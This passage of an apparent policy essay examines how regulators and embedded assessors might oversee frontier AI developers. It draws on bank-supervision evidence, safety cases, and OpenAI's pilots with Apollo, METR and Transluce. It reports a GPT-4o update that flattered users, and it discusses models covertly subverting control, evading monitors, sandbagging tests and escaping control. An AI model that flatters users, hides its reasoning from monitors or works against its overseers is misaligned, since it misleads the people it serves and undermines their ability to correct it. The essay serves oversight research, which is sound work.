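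The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in after the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ways to keep advanced models monitorable and, according to the researchers' joint letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the letter warned that communications about the dismissals might have a "chilling" effect on employees. The letter said the culture under threat had encouraged people to disagree openly about safety.

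A form would have recorded three dismissals and a breach of information policy. If it had also included a question about retaliation, OpenAI could have answered "none" in good faith, since it denies dismissing the researchers over their safety concerns. Even if the researchers are right about the reason, the EU code's wording might allow that answer, because the code protects people who give information to competent authorities and METR is a private nonprofit.

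An interviewer with access to the files could have found out much more. They could have started by reading the policy and the messages to METR, and asking what managers had told the researchers they could share. They would especially want to know whether other employees had sent METR similar material and kept their jobs. If so, both accounts could be partly true, because the three researchers could have broken a rule that the company enforced only against people it had come to distrust. METR was too close to the dispute to do the interviewing itself.

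A survey would help answer the separate question of whether the dismissals frightened other staff. Suppose 85% of safety staff had said in September that they would speak freely to an outside evaluator, and only 60% said so in November. That would be good evidence of a chilling effect, even if OpenAI had been completely right to fire the three. But the comparison requires a survey that asked the same question before the dismissals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts safety culture among the slower-moving things that auditors can examine periodically, with extra reviews after major changes such as serious incidents. Firing safety researchers should probably trigger one of those reviews, because what people are willing to say can change within a day.

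### Recording a decision and judging it

A form can record who approved a decision, on what date, which test results they had, who objected, and what answer the objector got. These facts are easiest to collect on the day of the decision, because six months later people may misremember how worried they were, especially if things went badly. An approver who has to sign a list of the available evidence also can't easily claim afterwards not to have seen it.

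But two companies could fill in the form identically after very different discussions. In one, the approver reads the objection, asks for another test and changes the plan if the result is bad. In the other, the approver has already promised a launch date and writes "considered and resolved" next to the objection. Bank examiners deal with this by asking managers how they became comfortable with a decision. American examiners also turn their judgment of management into a score from 1 to 5 as part of CAMELS, their rating of a bank's overall condition.

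Good outcomes don't prove that a developer made good decisions. Suppose a reckless developer takes a 5% risk of a serious accident with each launch, and a careful one takes a 1% risk. The reckless developer has about a 60% chance of getting through ten launches without an accident, and the careful one about 90%. Ten launches without an accident are therefore only about one and a half times as likely with the careful developer as with the reckless one. A regulator that relied on outcomes to tell the two apart would probably have to wait a long time, and the deciding evidence could be a disaster.

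At the end of the Snorre Alpha blowout, about 35 people stayed on the platform and broke several safety rules to regain control of the well (Wackers and Coeckelbergh 2008). They restored main power, although the rules required them to keep it off, and pumped in drilling mud until they stopped the flow. To judge whether they were right, we would need to know how likely they thought they were to ignite the gas and what they expected to happen if they left the well alone.

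### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. A few days later it published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong.

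Part of the cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the company's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

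The company had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague warning from experienced people. It launched because users had responded well, and later said that launching was the wrong decision.

A standard form could have recorded almost all of this: the good test scores, the user trial, the testers' remarks, the missing test and the reason for going ahead. It would also have included the approver's name, which OpenAI left out of its account. But a form couldn't have detected the flaw in OpenAI's reasoning. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in a user trial. Suppose a sycophantic version had an 80% chance of pleasing the trial users and a sound version had a 70% chance. A successful trial would then be slight evidence that the testers were right to be uneasy, yet OpenAI used it as the reason to overrule them. A good inspector could have exposed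 this by asking OpenAI what trial result it would have expected if the testers were right.

The decision looks worse now than it did then. A company that cancelled every launch because something felt slightly off might never release anything, and OpenAI could withdraw this update in about a day. How much the testers' unease should have counted also depends on how often they expressed it. If they had been uneasy about nine of the last ten updates and eight of those had turned out fine, it would carry little weight, but if they had been uneasy about only one, OpenAI should have stopped to find out why. A record of objections from every launch, including those that went well, would show how often they objected. Still, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and the company could have spent a few more days investigating what the testers had noticed.

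OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence rests on judgement and the test results look good. An overseer could check the second promise by asking how many launches such concerns have delayed since then. A count of zero would mean either that no model has raised such concerns or that OpenAI still lets good test results override them.

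### Safety cases

A safety case makes it easier to find this kind of mistake before a launch. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and attaches evidence to each. The author must also list assumptions and address contrary evidence.

For the GPT-4o update, the main claim might have been that the new version was no more likely to harm users than the old one. This would have required a supporting claim that OpenAI's tests covered the important ways a change of personality could do harm. A reviewer could then have asked which test covered flattery and learned that none did. The user trial could have supported a claim that people liked the model, but that would have had no obvious place in an argument about harm. The testers' remarks would have been evidence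 against the main claim, and the author would have had to answer them.

A form can record whether a safety case exists, who wrote it, and who reviewed it and when. Judging whether its evidence supports its claims takes an expert. Because a safety case sets out its argument in steps, experts who disagree can point to the step they reject.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, an old British military patrol aircraft, caught fire after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the accident (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork to document this belief, and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. When the contractor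 presented the work as finished, about 40% of the hazards it had identified were still marked "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but it didn't tell its customer these figures.

In that case, a simple form recording the number of unresolved hazards on the day someone signed would have helped. An AI regulator could ask for the same number, along with the dates of the safety case and the launch decision. A safety case finished the week after the developer decided to launch can't have had much influence on that decision.

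Developers would soon learn to get the dates right and close the hazards on time, so an inspector would also have to interview the approvers. The inspector could ask each one to explain the safety case's argument without notes, name its weakest step and say what result would have stopped the launch. An approver who can't think of any such result probably didn't use the safety case to decide.

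## How reliable are inspectors, and what limits their discretion?

An inspector who asks an approver to name the weakest step in a safety case must judge whether the answer is good enough, and another inspector might judge differently. Critics of discretion object to this inconsistency, and argue that inspectors can also grow too close to the company or penalize conduct no rule forbids. Most of the evidence comes from banking, where governments have relied on inspectors for well over a century.

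### Two examiners, one bank

Many American banks hold a state licence, and state and federal examiners take turns inspecting them on a schedule set by law. Both use the CAMELS rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two groups gave the same banks. Examiners can't choose which banks to visit under the schedule, so a consistent gap in ratings across many banks must come mostly from the examiners rather than from one group visiting weaker banks.

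Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often, so a bank's rating could fall and rise again without much change in the bank. Under federal examiners, banks also reported worse loans, more capital and lower profits. The leniency seems to have done harm, since more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. The researchers attributed the gap to the weight each side gave the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them.

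These examiners reached different judgements despite sharing a rulebook, so common rules do not guarantee consistent ratings. However, the study compares agencies with different priorities, and two examiners from the same agency may agree more often. A steady gap between agencies is also much easier to correct than disagreement that follows no pattern. If state ratings were always 0.2 points more lenient, for example, a reader could add 0.2 to them.

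The researchers could measure the gap only because there were thousands of banks and inspectors rotated among them. If five frontier developers each had their own assessor, nobody could tell whether the developer with the best report was the safest or had the most lenient assessor.

### When inspectors get too close

An inspector can come to serve the company under inspection through material or social capture. In material capture, the company can offer something the inspector wants, such as a job, a consulting contract or continued access to its models. Social capture develops through personal relationships and needs no such reward. After regular lunches with the engineers over a year, an inspector may adopt their view of which risks are normal and find it unpleasant to write something that would get a friend into trouble.

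Waiting periods and decent pay help prevent material capture. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can work for a bank they examined. The AI Evaluator Forum would also rule out evaluators that do other significant business with frontier developers.

These measures do little about friendships between inspectors and staff. The usual remedies for this social capture are to rotate inspectors, have some of them compare several companies, and give the evidence to a reviewer who has never met the staff. With rotation, inspectors spend more of their time learning. If it takes three months to learn how a developer's systems work, an inspector who leaves after a year has spent a quarter of the time learning, compared with a twelfth for one who stays three years. Replacing part of the team at a time would keep some of the knowledge. The AI Evaluator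 Forum also wants each developer to host several organizations and let them publish where their conclusions differ, which would make a captured team easier to spot.

The banking study's finding about job offers may not carry over to AI. A state bank examiner could hope for a somewhat better salary at a local bank, but a frontier developer can pay an assessor enough to make them rich.

### Should examiners stick to what they can measure?

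In 2025, American bank regulators began to narrow what examiners may object to. They told examiners to stop considering reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will hurt a bank. In October, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice". It would cover imprudent conduct only if it had materially harmed the bank's finances, was likely to do so, or posed a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve told its examiners to prioritize material financial risks over procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. The relaxation of bank supervision continued into 2026.

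The regulators have a serious argument, because an examiner can criticize a bank for something no rule mentions. The criticism is confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether it was fair. The bank can dispute it, but the same agency will be back next year, and giving in is often easier. Such power can also distract examiners from larger risks. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Meanwhile, rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds so much that depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

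One can also read those 31 findings in the examiners' favour. The examiners had noticed that the bank was badly managed, but nobody made it change. An examiner who must show that material financial harm is likely may have to wait until the accounts look bad, which can be too late at a fast-growing bank.

Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who used to oversee bank regulation as a governor of the Federal Reserve, accepts neither side's account entirely in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* He argues that discretion is necessary because regulators can't measure a bank's risk of failure directly. They have to set limits on substitutes, such as how much capital the bank holds, and a bank can stay within those limits while taking risks that defeat their purpose. Someone with access to the bank's internal information has to look for those risks. But Congress has never specified how safe supervisors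 should make banks, so it is hard to say what supervisors should be doing before a bank fails, and people can blame them after almost any failure.

The problems at Silicon Valley Bank and two other large banks that failed that spring lasted for years, under agency leaders from both parties. Tarullo warns against reading too much into three cases, but he thinks the causes are general. An examiner's superiors can't easily tell good work from bad, because the bank is as opaque to them as to everyone else. They respond by directing examiners' work more closely, which can discourage the judgement that justified sending examiners and burden banks with pointless demands. He concludes that supervision may be unfit for its purpose even when the people in charge believe in it. He thinks modest reforms might help a little, but artificial intelligence may ultimately be the best hope.

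A regulator of frontier AI faces the same temptation to control its inspectors with checklists, but it would then be paying for visits to collect information that companies could have submitted on a form. The newer solution, a "material financial risk" standard, would also be hard to copy, because bank examiners can calculate financial risk and AI has no equivalent measure. If AI inspectors could raise only measurable harms, they would have to ignore much of what makes their access useful.

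### A shortage of assessors, and pressure from above

Few organizations can do this work for AI. METR, for example, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR has a blind spot, both companies' assessments may share it. If a developer falls out with METR, the developer will have trouble finding a similarly experienced replacement, and METR will have lost one of the few companies worth assessing.

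Government inspectors wouldn't need the company's goodwill, but they would answer to politicians. The US Commerce Department has a testing centre for advanced AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, its officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Although this doesn't show that anyone has changed a test result, it does show that whoever can direct inspectors gains some control over how they use their discretion. An official who wanted to protect a favoured company would find it easier to steer an open-ended inquiry away from an awkward subject than to delete a question that every developer has to answer.

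### What OpenAI agreed to in November

For now, the companies set the terms of assessors' access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside those models).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main arrangements |
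|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; later, probably, its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
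| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and it pays for computing but not for the team's work.

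Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that remain internal. The last restriction matters a good deal because the public knows least about internal models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version and can also hear complaints about access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

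Apollo has a similar arrangement for redactions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions.

An earlier assessment at Anthropic suggests what such a right can mean in practice. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust,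 including how METR interpreted the redacted evidence, much of which it said had several plausible interpretations.

The rule on information from staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs and publish that. But if the engineer says that the team was afraid to delay a launch, there may be no log to find, and OpenAI is unlikely to formally confirm it. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also excludes much of the soft information that only a visitor can collect.

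NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and isn't on an approved list. An employee with something embarrassing to report would probably hesitate, especially a month after OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

### Is this employee-level access?

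In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow. She said that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Those conversations matter, she said, because they reveal what an assessor has missed. Transluce also says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is disappointed too, but he welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to host credible assessors.

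OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

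Both descriptions can be accurate. An assessor can see a few very sensitive things and still have far less freedom than an ordinary employee, who can join a discussion without knowing in advance that it will matter. OpenAI's caution is partly justified, because a pilot that leaked a training method would make every developer more reluctant to host the next one. But security can't explain every restriction. If assessors may already read unreleased models' reasoning on OpenAI's computers, letting them talk to an engineer who isn't on an approved list doesn't obviously add risk.

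The dispute has since intensified. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI was limiting the work to a single part of how it trained a single model. Researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might not be able to reach a definite conclusion.

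Charnock and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to developers. Assessors would start with the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to grant any further request or give them a specific reason for refusing. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and developers could redact sensitive information within narrow limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that OpenAI's own principles include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw, but without a deadline it would also let a company postpone bad news.

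### Fixing the question and leaving the evidence open

A regulator can limit an inspector's discretion without a full checklist by setting the question and letting the inspector decide what evidence would answer it. Apollo Research proposes a version of this, in which assessors try to verify or refute developers' safety claims. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. The claims concern subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors.

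| Claim | Evidence an assessor might choose |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks and their scoring; copies of the model from different stages |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | The developer's tests, and new ones designed to provoke it |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | A random sample of transcripts; alarms and what staff did about them |
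| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Planted examples; a search for activity that no monitor covers |

Assessors test the same claims at every developer, but they can choose which evidence to examine next based on what they find. If a transcript mentions a training task that seems to reward cheating, they can read the task. In the final report, they state whether the evidence supports each claim, refutes it or leaves it undecided, and explain why.

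This makes it much easier to compare results between two developers, or for the same developer in March and September. It would also allow a study similar to the bank study, with two teams independently examining the same claim at the same developer. A regulator would then learn how often qualified assessors disagree, which nobody knows yet. Developers would benefit too, because they could prepare for a known question and contest a finding on a stated point.

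The assessor's discretion shifts to deciding how much evidence is enough, which is hard when the claim is that something never happened. Suppose internal agents produce 10 million transcripts, and an assessor reads a random 3,000 and finds no attempted subversion. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10,000 attempts. If the assessor would recognize only half of the attempts in the transcripts, that limit doubles to 20,000. The third claim therefore depends heavily on the fourth, although one clear example of attempted subversion is enough to refute the third claim.

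Small changes in wording also matter. The fourth claim in the October proposal is that subversive reasoning would be detected. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced the agreement with OpenAI, the question is whether such reasoning would be *detectable*, a standard that is easier to meet. OpenAI's agents wrote out their reasoning before the Hugging Face attack, but no monitor was reading it. A company in that position could pass the November version and fail the October one. Calling tests "strong" leaves similar room for argument, so whoever writes the claims needs to define their terms as carefully as they would on a form.

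A developer can also make a claim easier to support by limiting its scope. "Training did not reward subversion" covers much more if it refers to every stage of training for every model in use than if it refers to one part of one model's training. Assessors should therefore report, with each result, the share of training or use they could examine, and "undecided" should count as a separate result, not a pass.

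Even four well-written claims would miss anything they don't mention. None of them would be refuted if an agent harmed outsiders while obeying its own developer's controls, a thief stole the weights, or a manager ignored a tester. A regulator could add claims about these, but only after someone had thought of them. It would be wise to let assessors spend part of their time, perhaps one day in five, without a claim to test, and to let them publish what they find under the same rules as their other findings.

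## When should an indicator move from inspection to a form, or back?

Assessors who spend some of their time inspecting without a specific claim to test will sometimes find the same problem at several developers. Once they know what to look for, a regulator can save them time by asking every developer about it on a form. If developers learn to give good answers without fixing the problem, or their work changes so much that the question no longer fits, assessors have to inspect for it again.

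### From inspection to a form

Suppose inspectors examine 40 internal deployments and find a serious weakness in eight. A form that asked whether agents had a password their task didn't require would have flagged six of those eight and only three of the 32 sound deployments. It would probably do worse on the next 40, because the inspectors chose this question from many possible ones after seeing which deployments were weak. The regulator should therefore test the question on new deployments before relying on it.

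Inspectors notice such patterns sooner if they can search one another's findings. *LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (2025) describes a tool that matches findings from a new investigation of a bank's internal models with similar ones from the past and from other banks. Assessors at rival AI developers would need permission to pool their findings.

An indicator also needs settled definitions before it can go on a form, and settling them can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, a reportable "critical" incident still has no settled definition. It also objects that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal AI law relies on measures of AI self-improvement and loss of control that nobody has developed yet.

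A regulator can test a definition by having two people apply it separately to the same cases. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test with AI models, which graded the importance of details from medical consultations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two models scored 0.18. With written grading rules, agreement rose to 0.66, though that test also used a different pair of models and different cases.

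Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research are still unsettled. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analysed the benchmarks. If developers had to report this number on a form, their answers might mostly reflect which method each had chosen.

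A yes-or-no question would tell an overseer much less than a question asking for an estimate and its uncertainty. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Not yet" was a defensible answer, but it left out both the estimate and its uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

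Better records can also make an indicator easier to standardize. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that evidence of how a company deployed a model is often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails, so a person has to piece it together. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a machine-readable record for each change to a company's code, which names the accountable developer and the reviewers and links to the logs of the AI sessions behind the change. Software could use such records to count the changes that nobody else reviewed, like the one in the paper's own example, where the accountable developer is also the reviewer. But the EU's AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties, so complete logs don't prove that anyone was overseeing the system.

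### Can AI tools read the evidence?

About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute that ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarizes. If each agent produced one page of records an hour and a person took two minutes to read a page, the records from each hour would take 1,000 hours to read, so AI tools will have to do most of the reading.

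Language models can review documents very well when the rules are clear. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), the best models made the right decision on 92% of legal invoices, compared with 72% for the best human reviewers, at less than 1% of the cost. Models are less reliable on harder documents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 900 financial documents and found that they still struggled to spot errors, especially in complex cases.

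Models are particularly bad at noticing what a document leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of using AI to check medical notes against consultation transcripts. Each test paired a correct note with a copy that contained one error. When the error was an added or changed fact, the AI rated the correct note higher in roughly 79% to 94% of pairs. When a fact was missing, it did so in only 50% to 63%, where chance is 50%. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had found the same weakness in earlier models, perhaps because a gap gives a model no text to attend to. Physicians in a separate experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a regulator that replaced people with AI readers could catch fewer omissions.

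The AI checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The version that caught the most omissions flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. Suppose developers file 1,000 incident summaries, 100 of which leave out an important fact. At the same rates, the AI would flag 37 of the 100 and 56 of the other 900. That would leave 63 incomplete summaries among the 907 it didn't flag, or 7%, not much better than the original 10%.

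In AI oversight, the missing fact could be that no monitor was running or that nobody answered an objection. A regulator can help by giving the AI a list of facts that every incident summary should contain, but that list is a kind of form, and it only covers omissions someone has foreseen.

The instructions given to an AI reviewer can also greatly change the error count. In *One note in three*, a companion study of errors in AI-written medical notes (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an AI reviewed the same suspected errors under a strict instruction and a lenient one. It confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. If each developer wrote its own instructions, their error counts would not be comparable. The regulator should write the instructions and treat any change to the wording or the model as a change to the field's definition.

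Someone also has to check the AI's work, and another AI may not add much. Fox and colleagues gave the stricter model a second opinion from a different company's model, with a third to break ties, but the share of notes with a confirmed error changed by only about one percentage point. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) notes that AI judges also tend to favour longer answers and their own output. METR therefore took a risk when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack that the model had taken part in.

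A physician on the research team upheld 20 of the 21 confirmed errors in a sample. The physician also checked nine suspected errors that the AI reviewers had rated important but then rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine. The strict instruction explains many such rejections, but someone who checked only the confirmed errors would have thought the AI was performing almost perfectly. A human checker should therefore review a sample of what the AI dismissed, and read some original records before seeing the summary, because a fluent summary makes it harder to notice what is missing.

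A summary is easier to check if every statement links to the records behind it. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of AI tools for analysing logs, describes systems that select and group the evidence before writing. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI summaries for material too sensitive to share directly, but outsiders can't follow links to that material, so at least one assessor should be able to open the originals on the developer's premises.

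An AI can also faithfully summarize a misleading record. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a model carried out a routine audit of medical prediction systems by itself, but reported random quirks of their training as faithfully as the patterns researchers had planted. An experienced inspector might check whether a strange result is real before passing it on. Inspectors are also more likely to pursue a vague concern, such as the GPT-4o testers' remark that the model felt slightly off, which would be easy to leave out of a summary full of good test scores.

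### From a form back to inspection

A form field stops being informative when every developer gets top marks. Leading AI benchmarks often reach this point within two years, according to a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A security field can also reach it for a good reason, such as when every developer uses multifactor authentication on all its accounts. The regulator can then stop comparing the answers, but it should keep the requirement, or developers may let the protection lapse unnoticed.

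A number can also stay accurate but stop tracking risk, as training compute has begun to do. A model may also score below its ability on a test without disclosing it.

Companies may learn to satisfy the form. Banks have lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models, as Mehta (2026) explains in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. International rules now limit the benefit by requiring a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. Mehta wants AI developers to report both their own risk score and a standard one. If a developer's own score were three and the standard score ten, an inspector could ask the developer to explain the difference.

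A form question can also become less informative because the work changes, even if nobody games it. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI reports that its average researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. If a developer reported in January that people reviewed every agent's output, they may have read it carefully. With almost twelve times as much agent work per researcher, the same answer could mean that they skim it. An inspector would have to watch a few reviews to find out, and the regulator might then replace the question with one about review time.

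### How many visits would reveal a bad field?

Suppose a developer has 60 internal deployments, 6 of which have a serious weakness. A form flags 60% of the weak deployments and 10% of the sound ones, or 3.6 + 5.4 = 9 deployments on average. Inspectors visit all the flagged deployments. The other 51 include 2.4 weak deployments on average. If inspectors also visit six of those 51 at random, and recognize every weakness they see, they will find 6 × 2.4/51 ≈ 0.28 more weak deployments on average.

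Now suppose the developer learns how to answer the form, and it catches only 30% of the weak deployments. That leaves 4.2 weak deployments among the 52.8 unflagged ones, but six random visits would still find only 0.48 of them on average. Inspectors would find nothing about 75% of the time when the form works and about 61% of the time when it has become less effective. A clean round of visits is therefore almost no evidence that the form still works.

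The regulator could pool the results from several developers. Four rounds a year at each of five similar developers would give 120 random visits, which would find an average of 5.6 weaknesses if the form worked and 9.5 if it had decayed at all five. Pooling makes the two cases easier to tell apart, but finding seven or eight weaknesses would be about equally likely in either.

Visits to flagged deployments give a clearer hint, because the number of weaknesses they reveal falls by half, from 3.6 to 1.8 a round. Unfortunately, it would fall by just as much if the developer had fixed half its weaknesses and the form still worked. The random visits can help distinguish these explanations:

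| | Form works | Form catches half as many | Developer fixes half its weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak deployments, out of 60 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Weaknesses found in flagged deployments | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Weaknesses left in unflagged deployments | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Found by six random visits | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Found by 120 random visits | 5.6 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

If finds in flagged deployments have halved, the regulator has to tell whether random visits yield 9.5 or 2.7 finds a year, which is much easier than telling 9.5 from 5.6. Random visits are therefore worth keeping, even though most rounds find nothing.

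Deeper checks could show sooner whether the form still works. Accidents, whistleblowers and attack tests also reveal serious weaknesses, and the regulator can look up what the developer reported on the form for each affected deployment. Of 30 such weaknesses, a working form would have flagged about 18 and a decayed one about 9. The count has to leave out weaknesses that inspectors found because of the form, since the form flagged all of those by definition.

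### Rules for adding and retiring fields

A new field should start with a trial in which every developer answers it for two or three reporting periods, without consequences, while inspectors carry on as before. The regulator would then check whether developers with the same practices gave the same answers, and whether visits to deployments flagged by the field found weaknesses more often than random visits did. In the example above, 40% of visits to flagged deployments find a weakness, compared with 10% of visits chosen at random from all 60. A trial will probably make the field look better than it is, since developers have little reason to game an answer that has no consequences, so the checks have to continue after the trial ends.

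Each field should also have a review date and a named official who has to justify keeping it. If nobody does, the field should lapse and the subject should go back to the inspectors. Otherwise, fields will stay until somebody argues for removing them, and the form will grow too long. The official might review questions about agents' permissions every six months and questions about whistleblower policies every two years. A serious incident should bring the date forward. Developers need time to change their systems, so the regulator should group ordinary changes into one or two updates a year.

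Between reviews, inspectors should answer some of the form's questions themselves and compare their answers with the developer's. They also need to check whether an accurate answer supports the conclusion people draw from it. For example, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

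A question on the form is probably no longer useful if no answer to it has changed anything the regulator did since the last review. Questions that serve as alarms should be an exception. For example, a form that asks whether a model has escaped the developer's control should keep that question even if every developer answers "no" for years. The regulator should also keep the answers to retired questions in case they become useful later.

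### Dashboards and early warnings

Several published proposals for tracking AI risk include some of these rules. Mehta covers the most of them. Developers would send reports on their internal models to a government clearing house, which would pass them to specialists in fields such as cybersecurity. The reports would include three scores. One of them, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

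ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is how autonomously it can act, and R is how many users and other systems it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. This moving scale makes scores hard to compare over time. If a rival releases a system with twice the reach of the previous leader, a model with an R of 0.4 drops to 0.2 and its score halves, though it is as dangerous as before. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, but a regulator would also need the unscaled figures.

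Another score is the number of hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours through a public interface count as much as 100 hours with full access to the model's internals. A developer could therefore raise its score with many hours of shallow testing, although Mehta proposes discounting testing that repeats earlier work.

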